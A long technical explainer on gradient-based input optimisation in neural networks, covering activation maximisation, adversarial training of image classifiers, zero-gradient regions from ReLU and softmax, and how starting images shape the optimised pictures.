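Many programs do add randomness to input ascent. Nguyen and colleagues list random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step among the common ways to make the images clearer. This turns the search into stochastic ascent on a different objective,

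A(x) = E_t[a(t(x))],

where t is a random transformation and E_t is the average over all the transformations that the program might draw. Computing the whole average would be slow or impossible. The program instead draws one t, applies it to the image, and backpropagates through both the network and the transformation, as if the transformation were an extra layer below the first. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of A, for the same reason that a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of F.

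For example, take the unit a = 2x₁ − x₂ and a transformation that swaps the two pixels half the time. Without the swap, the gradient is (2, −1). With it, the activation is 2x₂ − x₁ and the gradient is (−1, 2). Each step follows one of these gradients, and on average the image moves along (0.5, 0.5), which brightens both pixels equally. Ascent without the transformation would keep brightening the first pixel and darkening the second.

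Random transformations change the objective of input optimisation, whereas sampling minibatches leaves the training objective unchanged and reduces the computation per step. The transformations replace the original activation with an average, and an image that scores well on one may score badly on the other. This change is usually deliberate. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the method, under the name Expectation Over Transformation, because earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the viewpoint changed.

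How well this description fits depends on whether a program transforms the image itself or a copy. Zhu and Cangelosi transform a copy at each step and then update the original. Dai and colleagues replace the image with its transformed version before they take the gradient, so the effects of successive shifts and rescalings accumulate in the picture. Their search is also random, but it isn't exactly stochastic ascent on a fixed average.

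### Testing the result

People train a network so that it will work on new images, but a low training loss can't show that it does. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that stores every training example with its label and guesses the label of anything else. It makes no errors on the training set but is useless on new examples.

Held-out images solve this problem, for a reason that a short formula makes clear. Let E be the network's true error rate on all images of the relevant kind, and let E_n be its error rate on n images drawn at random. For a network chosen without any reference to those n images, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − p,

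|E − E_n| ≤ √(ln(2/p) / (2n)).

With 10,000 images and p = 0.05, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. This doesn't hold for the training images, because the program fitted the weights to them. Researchers therefore often divide their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing between the resulting networks, and a test set for estimating the chosen network's error.

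This test has no direct counterpart for a synthesised image. If the program computes an activation of 5.5 for an image, that value is exact, and more images couldn't correct it. The image isn't estimated from a sample, and nobody intends to apply it to new cases as a network applies its weights to new photographs.

People can misinterpret an optimised image, but they can check their interpretation against photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They revised their guess to fur texture, and the photographs that excited the unit broadly agreed, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The photographs are new data, but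 they test a hypothesis about the unit rather than the optimised image itself.

Another partial counterpart is to optimise an image on one network and test it on others. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) did this with adversarial images in *Defense That Attacks*. They altered 2,000 photographs to increase the loss of one network, the source, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. They then measured the accuracy of other networks, the targets, on the altered photographs. When sources and targets had all had ordinary training, the targets classified 33 per cent of the altered photographs correctly on average. Large classifiers of this kind typically get more than 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, so much of the effect carried over to networks that the search had not used.

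That result is probably higher than input optimisation would usually give, because Awad and colleagues chose an attack that transfers well between networks. Transfer also matters only for some questions, since a researcher studying what activates one unit in one network may learn a lot from an image that has no effect on any other network.

### Adversarial training nests the two searches

In adversarial training, a program optimises inputs inside the training loop, in order to make the network resistant to adversarial images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the aim as a single problem:

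min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖d‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + d, y) ].

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, L is the loss, and d is a change to the image. The condition ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value can change by more than ε. The inner part searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. The outer part searches for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. The inner search is input optimisation, but it is not activation maximisation because it maximises the loss rather than an activation.

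The program alternates between the two. It takes a minibatch of photographs, starts at a random point within the permitted distance of each, and repeats the update

x′ ← Π(x′ + α sign(∇ₓL))

a set number of times. The sign rule suits a limit on the largest change to any pixel, α is the step size, and Π resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. The program then keeps the altered images fixed and takes one ordinary SGD step on the weights. For MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 inner steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they used seven steps of 2 with ε = 8, on a scale of 0 to 255.

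The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and at least 89 per cent after the strongest attack tested. The same design with ordinary training reached 99.2 per cent on unaltered digits but only 6.4 per cent after a single sign step of size ε. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8 per cent of pictures altered by a 20-step attack.

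When the weights change, the worst image changes too, yet the outer step computes the weight gradient as if the image stayed fixed. A simple example shows why this can be correct. Suppose the inner problem is to maximise θd − ½d² over d. The best d is θ, and the maximum is ½θ², which has slope θ. Differentiating the original expression with respect to θ while holding d fixed gives d, which equals θ at the maximum. The two slopes agree because the function is level in d at its maximum, so a small change in d has no first-order effect. This argument holds only if the inner search succeeds. If θ = 2 and the search stops at d = 1, the computed slope is 1, half the true value.

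Danskin's theorem gives the general result for smooth functions and exact maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks have kinks and the inner search finds only approximate maxima. Their evidence that the method works anyway comes from experiments, in which the loss on the altered images fell steadily during training and restarting the inner search from many points gave similar losses.

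Adversarial training can fail when the inner search is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large sign step, the networks learned to handle those particular images but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still includes one-step training as a baseline because of a similar weakness called catastrophic overfitting. A strong inner search can also prevent a small network from learning. Some of the smallest MNIST networks trained against the multi-step attack assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

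Each inner step needs its own forward and backward pass, so K steps make training take roughly K + 1 times as much computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoid most of this extra computation by taking the weight gradient and the input gradient from the same backward pass. They update the weights and the images together, and repeat each minibatch several times so that the changes to each image build up. To keep the total number of steps constant, they make proportionally fewer passes through the training set. They compute each gradient with the other set of variables held fixed, but update both sets at once, so the next image step uses slightly changed weights.

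On CIFAR-10, a standard network took 780 minutes to train normally, 5,418 minutes with seven inner steps, and 785 minutes with the shared-pass method, which repeated each minibatch eight times. The shared-pass network correctly classified 46.8 per cent of pictures after a 20-step attack and 86.0 per cent of unaltered pictures, compared with 45.8 and 87.3 per cent for the network trained with seven inner steps. At least in this setting, then, training could drop the strict alternation between the two searches with little loss of accuracy.

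A different shortcut, called YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), uses the formula Wᵀδ directly. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that, when the weights are fixed, only the first layer's weights connect directly to the image. YOPO therefore computes δ once and reuses it while updating the image, which avoids repeated passes through the rest of the network. In the two-pixel network, the reused δ would be exact as long as both ReLUs stayed on.

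Awad and colleagues used the shared-pass method to train their own resistant networks, and found that adversarial images made on these networks transferred better than images made on ordinary ones. Images from the resistant networks cut the average accuracy of other adversarially trained networks to 13 per cent, while images from ordinary networks left it at 48 per cent.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) removes the inner search. It computes small adversarial changes from the trained weights, using a linear approximation to the network around each image, and never differentiates with respect to the input. On MNIST this takes about as much computation as 2.8 inner steps. The resulting networks match those trained with 40 inner steps when the change's Euclidean length is at most 1.2 per cent of the image's. For larger changes they do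 worse, as expected of an approximation that is accurate only near the starting image.

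## Where do flat regions come from, and what do they do to the image?

Gradient ascent can move an image only where the landscape slopes. At x = 6 on the two-peak landscape, the slope was tiny but not zero, so a long enough search would have reached the peak. A network with ReLU units can also have regions where the slope is exactly zero, and a search that starts in one of them never moves.

### Facets, kinks and edges

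The two-pixel network used to illustrate the weight and input gradients has a flat region. Its first-layer sums are h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, and its output is a = ReLU(h₁) + 2 ReLU(h₂). Each ReLU is either on or off, which divides the plane of possible images into four regions.

| Units that are on | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ + x₂ | (2, 1) |
| Only the first | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
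| Only the second | x₁ + 2x₂ | (1, 2) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

These flat regions are a special case of the facets that make up a ReLU network's landscape. While the same units stay on, every layer computes weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The whole function is therefore piecewise linear.

Inside a region, the activation is either constant or rises steadily in some direction, so a strict local maximum, an image with a higher activation than all its near neighbours, can't lie there. It has to lie at a kink, like the peak of −|x|, or at a limit on the pixel values. If both pixels of the small network must stay between −1 and 1, the highest activation is 3, at (1, 1). The image (1, −1) is also a strict local maximum, with an activation of 2, because only the first unit is on there and its gradient (1, −1) points straight out of the permitted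 square.

### Why the image needs a limit

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the image by a positive number c multiplies every sum by c, and so

f(cx) = c f(x).

The images (2, 1) and (20, 10) show the same pattern at different contrasts, but they give activations of 5 and 50. With biases, the activation is no longer exactly proportional to the contrast. But as an image is scaled up, the set of active units eventually stops changing, and the activation then changes at a constant rate. If that rate is positive for even one pattern, the activation has no maximum.

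Unconstrained ascent therefore tends to drive up the contrast. The input step from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1.1) in the earlier example did nothing else. The fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues imposed prevents this, and so does the penalty λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues subtracted. In a bias-free network the two are closely related. Write x = cu, where u has length 1. The penalised objective becomes

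c f(u) − λc²,

which is greatest at c = f(u)/(2λ), where it equals f(u)²/(4λ). Provided that some image has a positive activation, the best u is the one with the largest f(u), whatever λ is. So λ sets the contrast of the best image but not its pattern, and a fixed norm leads to the same pattern.

Limiting each pixel can produce a different best image than limiting the norm. With the norm held at 1, the small network responds most strongly to (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), where one pixel is twice as bright as the other. With each pixel limited to between −1 and 1, the best image has two equally bright pixels.

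### Inactive ReLUs

At x = (−2, −1), the small network's sums are (−1, −2). Both ReLUs are off, so the activation and the gradient are zero. The update therefore leaves the image unchanged, however large η is. This flat region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and a start in a random direction from the origin has about a 20 per cent chance of landing in it.

In a large network, a lower layer is much less likely to make the whole gradient zero, because all the units in that layer that affect the target would have to be off at once. The target's own ReLU is a more likely cause. If the program maximises the output of a ReLU unit and that unit is off for the starting image, the gradient is zero even if every other unit is on.

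Flatness can also affect only part of an image. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) gives an example in which the objective applies a ReLU to each pixel and sums the results. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), so an all-white image maximizes the objective. When the search starts from noise, the pixels above zero rise to 1, but those below zero have no gradient and keep their starting values. If half the pixels start below zero, the final image mixes white pixels with leftover noise and reaches half the maximum activation.

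A leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope s instead of zero, which turns this plateau into a slow climb. With s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 reaches white in 5 steps, while one at −0.5 takes 500 steps to reach zero and 10 more to reach white. Linse and colleagues call this the "race of patterns". If the ascent stops too early, parts of the image may be prominent only because they started with positive inputs.

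Linse and colleagues argue that such failures cast doubt on whether activation maximisation is useful in practice. The example exaggerates the problem, because each pixel in it has just one ReLU. In ResNet-18, the classifier they test next, each colour value feeds nearly 800 units in the first layer, and some of them are almost certain to be on. A real pixel will therefore seldom lose its gradient entirely, though units that are off will contribute nothing to it.

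### Saturated sigmoids and softmax

Erhan and colleagues' networks used the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.000045 at z = ±10, where the unit is said to be saturated. Slopes in successive layers multiply, so two layers with z = 5 shrink the gradient about as much as one layer with z = 10. At z = 20, a program that computes the slope from this formula in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds σ to 1 and gets a slope of exactly zero.

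Saturation at the top of the target unit's sigmoid does little harm, because the activation can barely rise any further. Saturation at the bottom can stop the search before the activation has risen at all. In a lower layer, saturation at either end weakens the gradient that reaches the pixels.

Softmax causes a similar problem when the objective is a class probability p. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), while the derivative of log p is 1 − p.

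| p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of the logit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

A classifier with 1,000 categories gives each a probability of 0.001 if an image favours none of them. Noise can therefore be a poor place to start maximising p, but taking the logarithm makes the slope about a thousand times steeper there. The logarithm doesn't help when p is close to 1. If the other 999 logits are equal, p reaches 0.999 once the target's logit is 13.8 higher than theirs, and from then on both p and log p are nearly flat. The logit has no upper limit, and images in Linse and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments reached average logits of about 300.

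### Why logits give better pictures than probabilities

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether optimising logits gives better pictures than optimising class probabilities because it avoids suppressing rival classes or because softmax is hard to optimise through. Suppressing rivals can greatly increase the target's probability on its own. If all 1,000 logits are equal, raising the target's logit by 10 raises its probability to 0.957. Lowering the other 999 logits by 10 has the same effect, although the image then contains no more evidence for the target class than before.

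The gradients help to separate the two explanations. With P_k for the probability of class k and c for the target class,

∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k,

∇P_c = P_c ∇ log P_c.

The sum suppresses rival classes. It weights each class by its current probability, so if "papillon" has a probability of 0.9, a search for "Samoyed" mostly removes whatever looks like a papillon. Maximising the logit leaves this sum out.

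The second line shows that P_c and log P_c have gradients in the same direction that differ only in length. *Feature Visualization* reports trying the logarithmic form, computed with LogSumExp, and finding it no better than the raw probability. This is only weak evidence against the idea that tiny gradients were the problem, because most of the article's images were made with Adam, which cancels most of the gradient's size, so with Adam the change should have had little effect. But Adam should also have already dealt with tiny gradients, and the probabilities still gave worse pictures. Suppression of rival classes therefore seems the likelier explanation, unless softmax makes the search harder for a reason unrelated to the gradient's length.

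### What a stalled search looks like

A completely flat start is easy to recognise because the image stays as noise and the activation is the same at every step, but other cases are easier to misread.

Sometimes only a small patch of the image changes, because a unit in a convolutional network depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. After three layers of 3 by 3 filters, for example, a unit depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, or 49 of the 50,176 in a 224 by 224 image. Pixels outside the patch have a gradient of exactly zero and keep their starting values. They have no effect on the unit, so leaving them unchanged is not a failure of the search. Maximising the whole channel, which has a unit at every position, changes the whole image.

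A search can also stop early and look finished. Erhan and colleagues ended theirs when the activation had nearly stopped rising, but that happens on a plateau as well as at a summit. It can even happen on a steep slope, if the search is zigzagging along a ridge. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ − 10|x₁ − x₂|,

a ridge with straight sides like those in a ReLU network. At (0.05, 0) the gradient is (−9, 11), and a step with η = 0.01 crosses the ridge to (−0.04, 0.11). There the gradient is (11, −9), and the next step returns to the original side at (0.07, 0.02). The image has moved 0.28 in total but ends up only 0.028 from where it began. The objective has fallen from −0.45 to −1.43 and come back to −0.41.

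The length of the gradient distinguishes the two cases. It is 14.2 at both points on the ridge but would be close to zero on a plateau. Running the search for much longer is another useful test. *Feature Visualization* reports that results seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, and concludes that the search was "just moving very slowly" and hadn't converged.

A smooth ridge can produce this pattern. Suppose the ground curves 1,000 times more sharply across the ridge than along it. The sharp curve limits the step size, so a typical safe step covers only 0.1 per cent of the remaining distance to the summit. The search covers about 10 per cent of the distance in 100 steps, 63 per cent in 1,000 and nearly all of it in 10,000. Preconditioning can speed up such a climb, but the report of slow improvement does not prove that ridges caused it.

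Linse and colleagues' experiments also show that a short run can be misleading. Without regularisation, the average logit of their ordinary ResNet-18 images rose from about 40 after 10 steps to about 300 after 500.

### Remedies for a zero gradient

The simplest remedy is to maximise the target's weighted sum instead of its output after the ReLU or sigmoid, as Erhan and colleagues did. Suppose the target is the second unit of the small network and the search starts at (−2, −1). The unit's output is flat there, but its sum is −2 and has the gradient (0.5, 1). With η = 0.1, each step raises the sum by 0.125, so it reaches zero after 16 steps. Maximising the sum doesn't help when the units below the target are off. For example, the small network's final output a has no ReLU of its own, but it is also flat at (−2, −1).

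Averaging over a channel gives the search many chances to find a gradient. If a channel has 196 positions and noise turns each one on independently with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that all are off is about 0.004 per cent. Neighbouring positions aren't independent, so the true chance is higher. Restarting from new noise also gives the search more chances. Three random starts on the small network would all land in the flat wedge less than 1 per cent of the time. If a unit almost never responds to noise, a photograph that already activates it is a better starting point.

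Normalising the gradient means dividing it by its own length, so that every step moves the image by the same distance. Linse and colleagues did this in their ResNet-18 tests. It keeps the search moving when a saturated sigmoid or a very small probability makes the gradient tiny, but it doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, because a zero gradient has no direction to follow.

Lucid, the software library published with *Feature Visualization*, includes a rule that changes the backward pass. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* contains a version for PyTorch. The program computes the ordinary gradient at a layer of ReLUs. If this is zero for the entire layer, the program also lets the gradient through the inactive units, but only where it would raise their sums. The rule applies only for the first 16 steps.

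At (−2, −1), the redirected gradient is (2, 1). With η = 0.1, 11 steps bring the image to (0.2, 0.1), where both units are on and ordinary ascent can work. With η = 0.05, the 16 steps bring it only to (−0.4, −0.2), still inside the wedge, and the search stalls again. The rule also has no effect on an image with both active and inactive pixels, like Linse and colleagues' noisy picture, because the layer's ordinary gradient isn't entirely zero.

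Linse and colleagues' own method, ProxyGrad, does cover that case. It keeps ordinary ReLUs in the forward pass but treats them as leaky in the backward pass throughout the search. The resulting direction isn't the true gradient, so even a tiny step may lower the activation. In practice, ProxyGrad reached higher activations than ordinary ascent. Starting from noise on a grey background, its ResNet-18 images had an average logit of about 50 after 10 steps, compared with 40 for ordinary ascent, and about 330 after 500 steps, compared with 300. With slight blurring and rotation at each step, the averages after 500 steps were 130 for ProxyGrad and 100 for ordinary ascent.

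Using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes generally gave lower activations on the original network than ordinary ascent did. This is unsurprising, since it optimises the image for a slightly different network. Too large a slope in the backward pass also caused problems. With a slope of 0.3, the image for "poncho" contained animal faces.

These gains are useful but modest. Ordinary ascent still reached 300, so inactive ReLUs can't have been stopping it in most of these runs.

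### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Vision transformers usually replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function whose slope is small but not zero for most negative sums. GELU's output is lowest when the sum is near −0.75, and it rises slightly towards zero as the sum falls further. If a unit's sum starts at −3, ascent on its output would therefore lower the sum further, where the slope is even flatter. Maximising the sum instead of the output avoids this problem.

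Zhu and Cangelosi chose targets that don't have this problem. They maximised logits and the hidden dimensions that run through a transformer's layers, which have no GELU of their own, and they combined each dimension's values from all parts of the image. Both kinds of target produced patterned images. The difficulty they discuss is noise in the images, not a missing gradient. We should also expect a transformer's image to change in more than a small patch, because self-attention mixes information from the entire image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) make this point in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, where one feature they studied seemed to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose elsewhere in the picture.

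For sparse autoencoders, the risk of starting in a flat region depends on how the encoder computes its features. The encoder in *SALVE* uses plain weighted sums that can be positive or negative, so a feature has no off state where the gradient is zero. Starting from noise, gradient ascent on a "golf ball" feature produced circular shapes and then recognisable golf balls.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which analyses models that control robots, uses an encoder that keeps only the k largest sums and sets the rest to zero. This makes a dead start much more likely. If k = 2 and the sums are 5, 3 and 1, the third feature's output is zero and so is its gradient, even though its sum is positive. The output stays at zero until the sum passes 3, and then jumps to just over 3. Maximising the sum instead of the output would restore the gradient. The same encoder also rescales its input to a fixed length,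 which limits every feature's response however high the contrast.

The clearest reports of bad starting points come from work on text. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for prompts that activate sparse-autoencoder features in the language model Gemma 2 2B, and found that success depended strongly on the starting prompt. Such features are trained to be inactive on most inputs. If an inactive feature has a zero gradient, a method that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps cannot rank them.

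Cardoso and colleagues begin the search without gradients. Their program starts with single-token prompts, adds tokens that the language model rates as likely, and keeps the prompts that score best when it runs the model on them. It then starts using gradients, but in only half of its rounds on average. They report that this method consistently beats earlier ones. They attribute the earlier failures to local optima, but a zero gradient would cause the same failures, and starting without gradients helps with both problems.

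## Do different starting images lead to different results?

Gradient ascent only climbs, so the starting image should determine which basin of attraction the search is in, and therefore the final picture. As on the two-peak landscape, two runs of activation maximisation should give different pictures unless they start in the same basin.

The small two-pixel network is simple enough that we can calculate where each start leads. Suppose a program picks a starting image at random from the square where both pixels lie between −1 and 1, then runs projected gradient ascent. Half of the starts lead to the higher maximum at (1, 1) and 31 per cent to the lower one at (1, −1). The other 19 per cent lie in the flat wedge and never move. The starts divide sharply because a search in this network never leaves the region where it begins. For example, where only the first unit is on, each step along (1,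 −1) raises that unit's sum and lowers the other's, so the other unit stays off.

Nobody can map the basins this way for an image with 150,000 numbers, so the evidence comes from running the search many times and comparing the results.

### Repeated runs from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues made the first such comparison, using nine random starts per unit. They used two older designs, a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder, which both learn from unlabelled images one layer at a time. They trained the networks on either 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or 100,000 natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels.

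Most of the nine starting images led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations were close together, though Erhan and colleagues don't report the values. The result surprised them because a third-layer unit's response can have several peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses were nearly "unimodal" (single-peaked).

One possible reason is that these units were nearly linear. With a fixed norm, a linear unit has exactly one peak, and ascent reaches it from any starting point except the one exactly opposite. Erhan and colleagues point out that when the first layer's sigmoids are not saturated, the gradient of a second-layer unit points in roughly the same direction whatever the image. Such a unit would have a landscape much like that of a linear unit. On somewhat larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer converged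 to a single optimum, which they attribute to the patches' greater complexity.

Nine runs are also too few to rule out other basins. If a share q of random starts leads to another basin, the chance that none of the nine runs reaches it is (1 − q)⁹, which is 39 per cent for q = 0.1 and still 5 per cent for q = 0.28. Nine identical pictures would therefore be compatible with a quarter of all starts leading to different ones.

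Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested many more units but with a different kind of search. They designed XDream for experiments on living neurons, where no gradient is available. A separate network, called a generator, turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. The program keeps 20 codes at a time and measures how strongly the target responds to each code's image. It then makes 20 new codes by combining and randomly altering the old ones, favoring those that scored well. A run lasts 500 rounds, or 10,000 images.

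Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on units in artificial networks instead of neurons, using about 100 units from each layer they studied. They repeated the search for each unit from ten different random sets of codes. On average, changing the starting codes made no difference to the final activation, and the standard deviation of the change was below 10 per cent. The resulting images differed in their pixels, but Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, an earlier account of the work, report that they shared high-level features such as colours and shapes.

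This is only indirect evidence about gradient ascent. Each XDream run begins from 20 codes, and its random alterations can move the search off a low peak, so we should expect it to depend less on its start than a greedy search with one candidate does. The generator also limits the search to images it can produce.

Still, some starts were better than others. Xiao and Kreiman started from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, 20 from the middle of the ranking, or the 20 that activated it least. For CaffeNet's class outputs, with one method of converting photographs into codes, each move to a better group raised the final activation by an average of 0.35 times the best photograph's activation. With another method the gain was only 0.06, and in an early layer neither method gave a clear gain. The middle and worst photographs did about as well as random codes. So, at least in the upper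 layers, testing 10,000 images from a random start did not always find the highest activation, as the 2019 account acknowledges.

### Starting from averaged photographs

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) chose starting images to bring out the different types of image that excite a unit, which they call its facets. For example, a "grocery store" output has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront.

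They ran each class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through CaffeNet and recorded 4,096 activations per photograph in the layer below the class outputs. They compressed each photograph's activations to 50 numbers, then placed it on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that tends to put similar items close together. A clustering program divided the map into ten groups. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and ran gradient ascent from each blurry average, with regularisers to keep the image smooth.

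The ten starting images often led to clearly different pictures. For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some runs produced rows of seats and others the outside of the building. The facets of hidden units became more varied in higher layers, while units in the lowest two layers had no noticeable facets.

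These pictures might differ only because the ascent left much of the starting image in place. In a relevant test, Nguyen and colleagues took two training photographs from different clusters of one class, made eight blends that changed gradually from one to the other, and started a search from each blend. If the ascent merely preserved its starting image, each search should end with a blend of the two photographs.

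For "ostrich", one photograph showed large heads against a blue sky, and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. The searches generally ended at one type of scene or the other, with no hybrid. They also redrew the birds, so even a search that started from an unmixed photograph ended with a different number of ostriches. We would expect a sudden switch between two outcomes if the line of blends crosses from one basin into another.

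Some runs ended in a different facet from the one in which they began. For "fishing reel", the series of starts had a photograph of a fisherman against water and sky at one end. The two starts nearest that end led to a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman scene appeared only from the third start on. For "bell pepper", starts from a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one both led to a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may have a much larger basin because they are more common, or that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. They also found a hidden unit for which starts from a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog.

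Gradient ascent that starts from a photograph may therefore end at a local maximum that doesn't resemble it. The test is informative but small. Nguyen and colleagues show results for three classes and judge the images by eye.

Their results are compatible with those of Erhan and colleagues if random noise usually falls in one wide basin. Noise images differ at every pixel but are very similar overall, so restarting from noise explores only a narrow range of starting images. If a program draws each number in a CaffeNet image at random between 0 and 1, the average blueness of the top half will almost always be within 0.006 of 0.5. No realistic number of restarts would produce a starting image with a blue sky over green grass, but an average of 15 outdoor photographs can easily have that layout.

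Clustering needs a collection of photographs, and it can't provide a starting image for a facet that none of them shows. Nguyen and colleagues also set the number of clusters by hand and leave open how many facets each unit has. Ten different pictures don't prove that a unit has ten facets, and a cluster that mixes several kinds of photograph may hide some facets.

### Different pictures with equal activations

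Two runs can reach the same activation with different pictures because the objective itself ignores the difference. Take the total response of a convolutional channel, and let T shift an image sideways, with the part that leaves one edge re-entering at the other. Apart from effects at the edges,

a(Tx) = a(x),

because the channel applies the same weights at every position. A shifted copy of the best image is therefore another best image. The gradient shifts in the same way, ∇a(Tx) = T∇a(x), so a search from shifted noise produces a shifted copy of the same picture.

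Many networks reduce the image's resolution from layer to layer, so the rule holds only for certain shifts. If the channel has one unit for every 16 pixels in each direction, a 224 by 224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 equivalent versions. A noise image and its shifted copies are all equally likely starting points. Two runs that find the same pattern would therefore put it in the same place only about 1 time in 196, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would usually count the results as different.

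Other units have a continuous range of equally good images. Let u and v be two striped images of norm 1, where v is u moved sideways by a quarter of a stripe cycle, so that u·v = 0. A unit that detects such stripes wherever they lie could compute

a = √((u·x)² + (v·x)²).

If the norm of x is held at 1, the highest possible activation is 1, and every image of the form

x = u cos φ + v sin φ

reaches it. The angle φ, called the phase, sets how far the stripes have moved. The best images therefore form a circle. The gradient is ((u·x)u + (v·x)v)/a, which increases the u and v components of the image in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same throughout the climb. The final phase comes entirely from the starting noise. The landscape has only one summit, in the shape of a ring, but almost every start gives a different picture.

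Trained networks contain units of roughly this kind. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that all strongly excite one unit but differ as much as possible from each other. Some units in the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, responded almost equally to every phase, and others tolerated small smooth distortions. The corresponding layers of another classifier, ResNet-50, behaved differently.

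Erhan and colleagues suggested that if different starting images led to different optima, one could average them, keep the best, or display them all. Averaging can fail for the striped unit, because stripes with phases of 0° and 180° are negatives of each other and average to a blank image, which gives an activation of zero.

### A hundred thousand restarts

The largest of these experiments concerns adversarial images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the inner search of adversarial training was reliable, given that the loss has many local maxima. They took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran the search from 100,000 random points within the permitted distance of each image, using both normally and adversarially trained networks.

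Mądry and colleagues describe the final losses for each image as very concentrated and without outliers. They show the losses in histograms but don't give a figure for the spread. In a plot of 20 runs, the loss rose similarly each time and levelled off after a small number of steps.

The images behind those similar losses were far apart. The distances between them were close to the expected distance between two random points in the permitted region. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, that distance is about

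ε√(2 × 784/3) ≈ 6.9,

ignoring the limits on brightness. The greatest possible distance is 16.8. The changes to the original image were also nearly at right angles to each other, as random directions in such a large space usually are. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

These searches reached similar objective values at very different points. But the objective may have a simpler shape in a small region around one photograph than across the whole space of images, and it can rise in several ways because the search can push the network towards any wrong class. The result makes similar activations from different starts less surprising, but it doesn't show how many kinds of picture activation maximisation will produce.

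### Separate summits or a connected ridge

A dip in activation between two images suggests that they lie on separate peaks, but doesn't prove it. Xiao and Kreiman found such dips when they blended the codes of two optimised images. In CaffeNet's upper layers, the midpoint excited the unit less than either end. They explain that strong images may form separate groups or a single curved group. The striped unit is an example of a curved group. The straight line from 0° to 180° passes through the blank image, but a half-circle of equally good images joins the same two ends.

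Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such detours in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They began with two images, A and C, that the network confidently assigned to the same class, and found the point B with the highest loss on the straight line between them. They then optimised B for that class, allowing only changes at right angles to the line, to get B′. The path from A to B′ to C goes around the barrier.

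The loss here is −log P, where P is the probability of the class. Across 5,000 pairs of photographs, the highest loss on the straight line averaged 2.27, or a probability of about 10 per cent. The detour could keep the loss below 0.001, or the probability above 99.9 per cent. The detour also worked for two "golf ball" images that the program had synthesised from noise, one partly recognisable and the other a fine pattern with no obvious object. Vrabel and colleagues report finding a low-loss path between every pair they tested, though some paths needed several bends.

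They found similar paths in an untrained ResNet-18 with small images, so learning can't fully explain the connections. They conjecture that in very high-dimensional spaces, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected. Their proof is only a sketch and relies on an independence assumption they call unrealistic.

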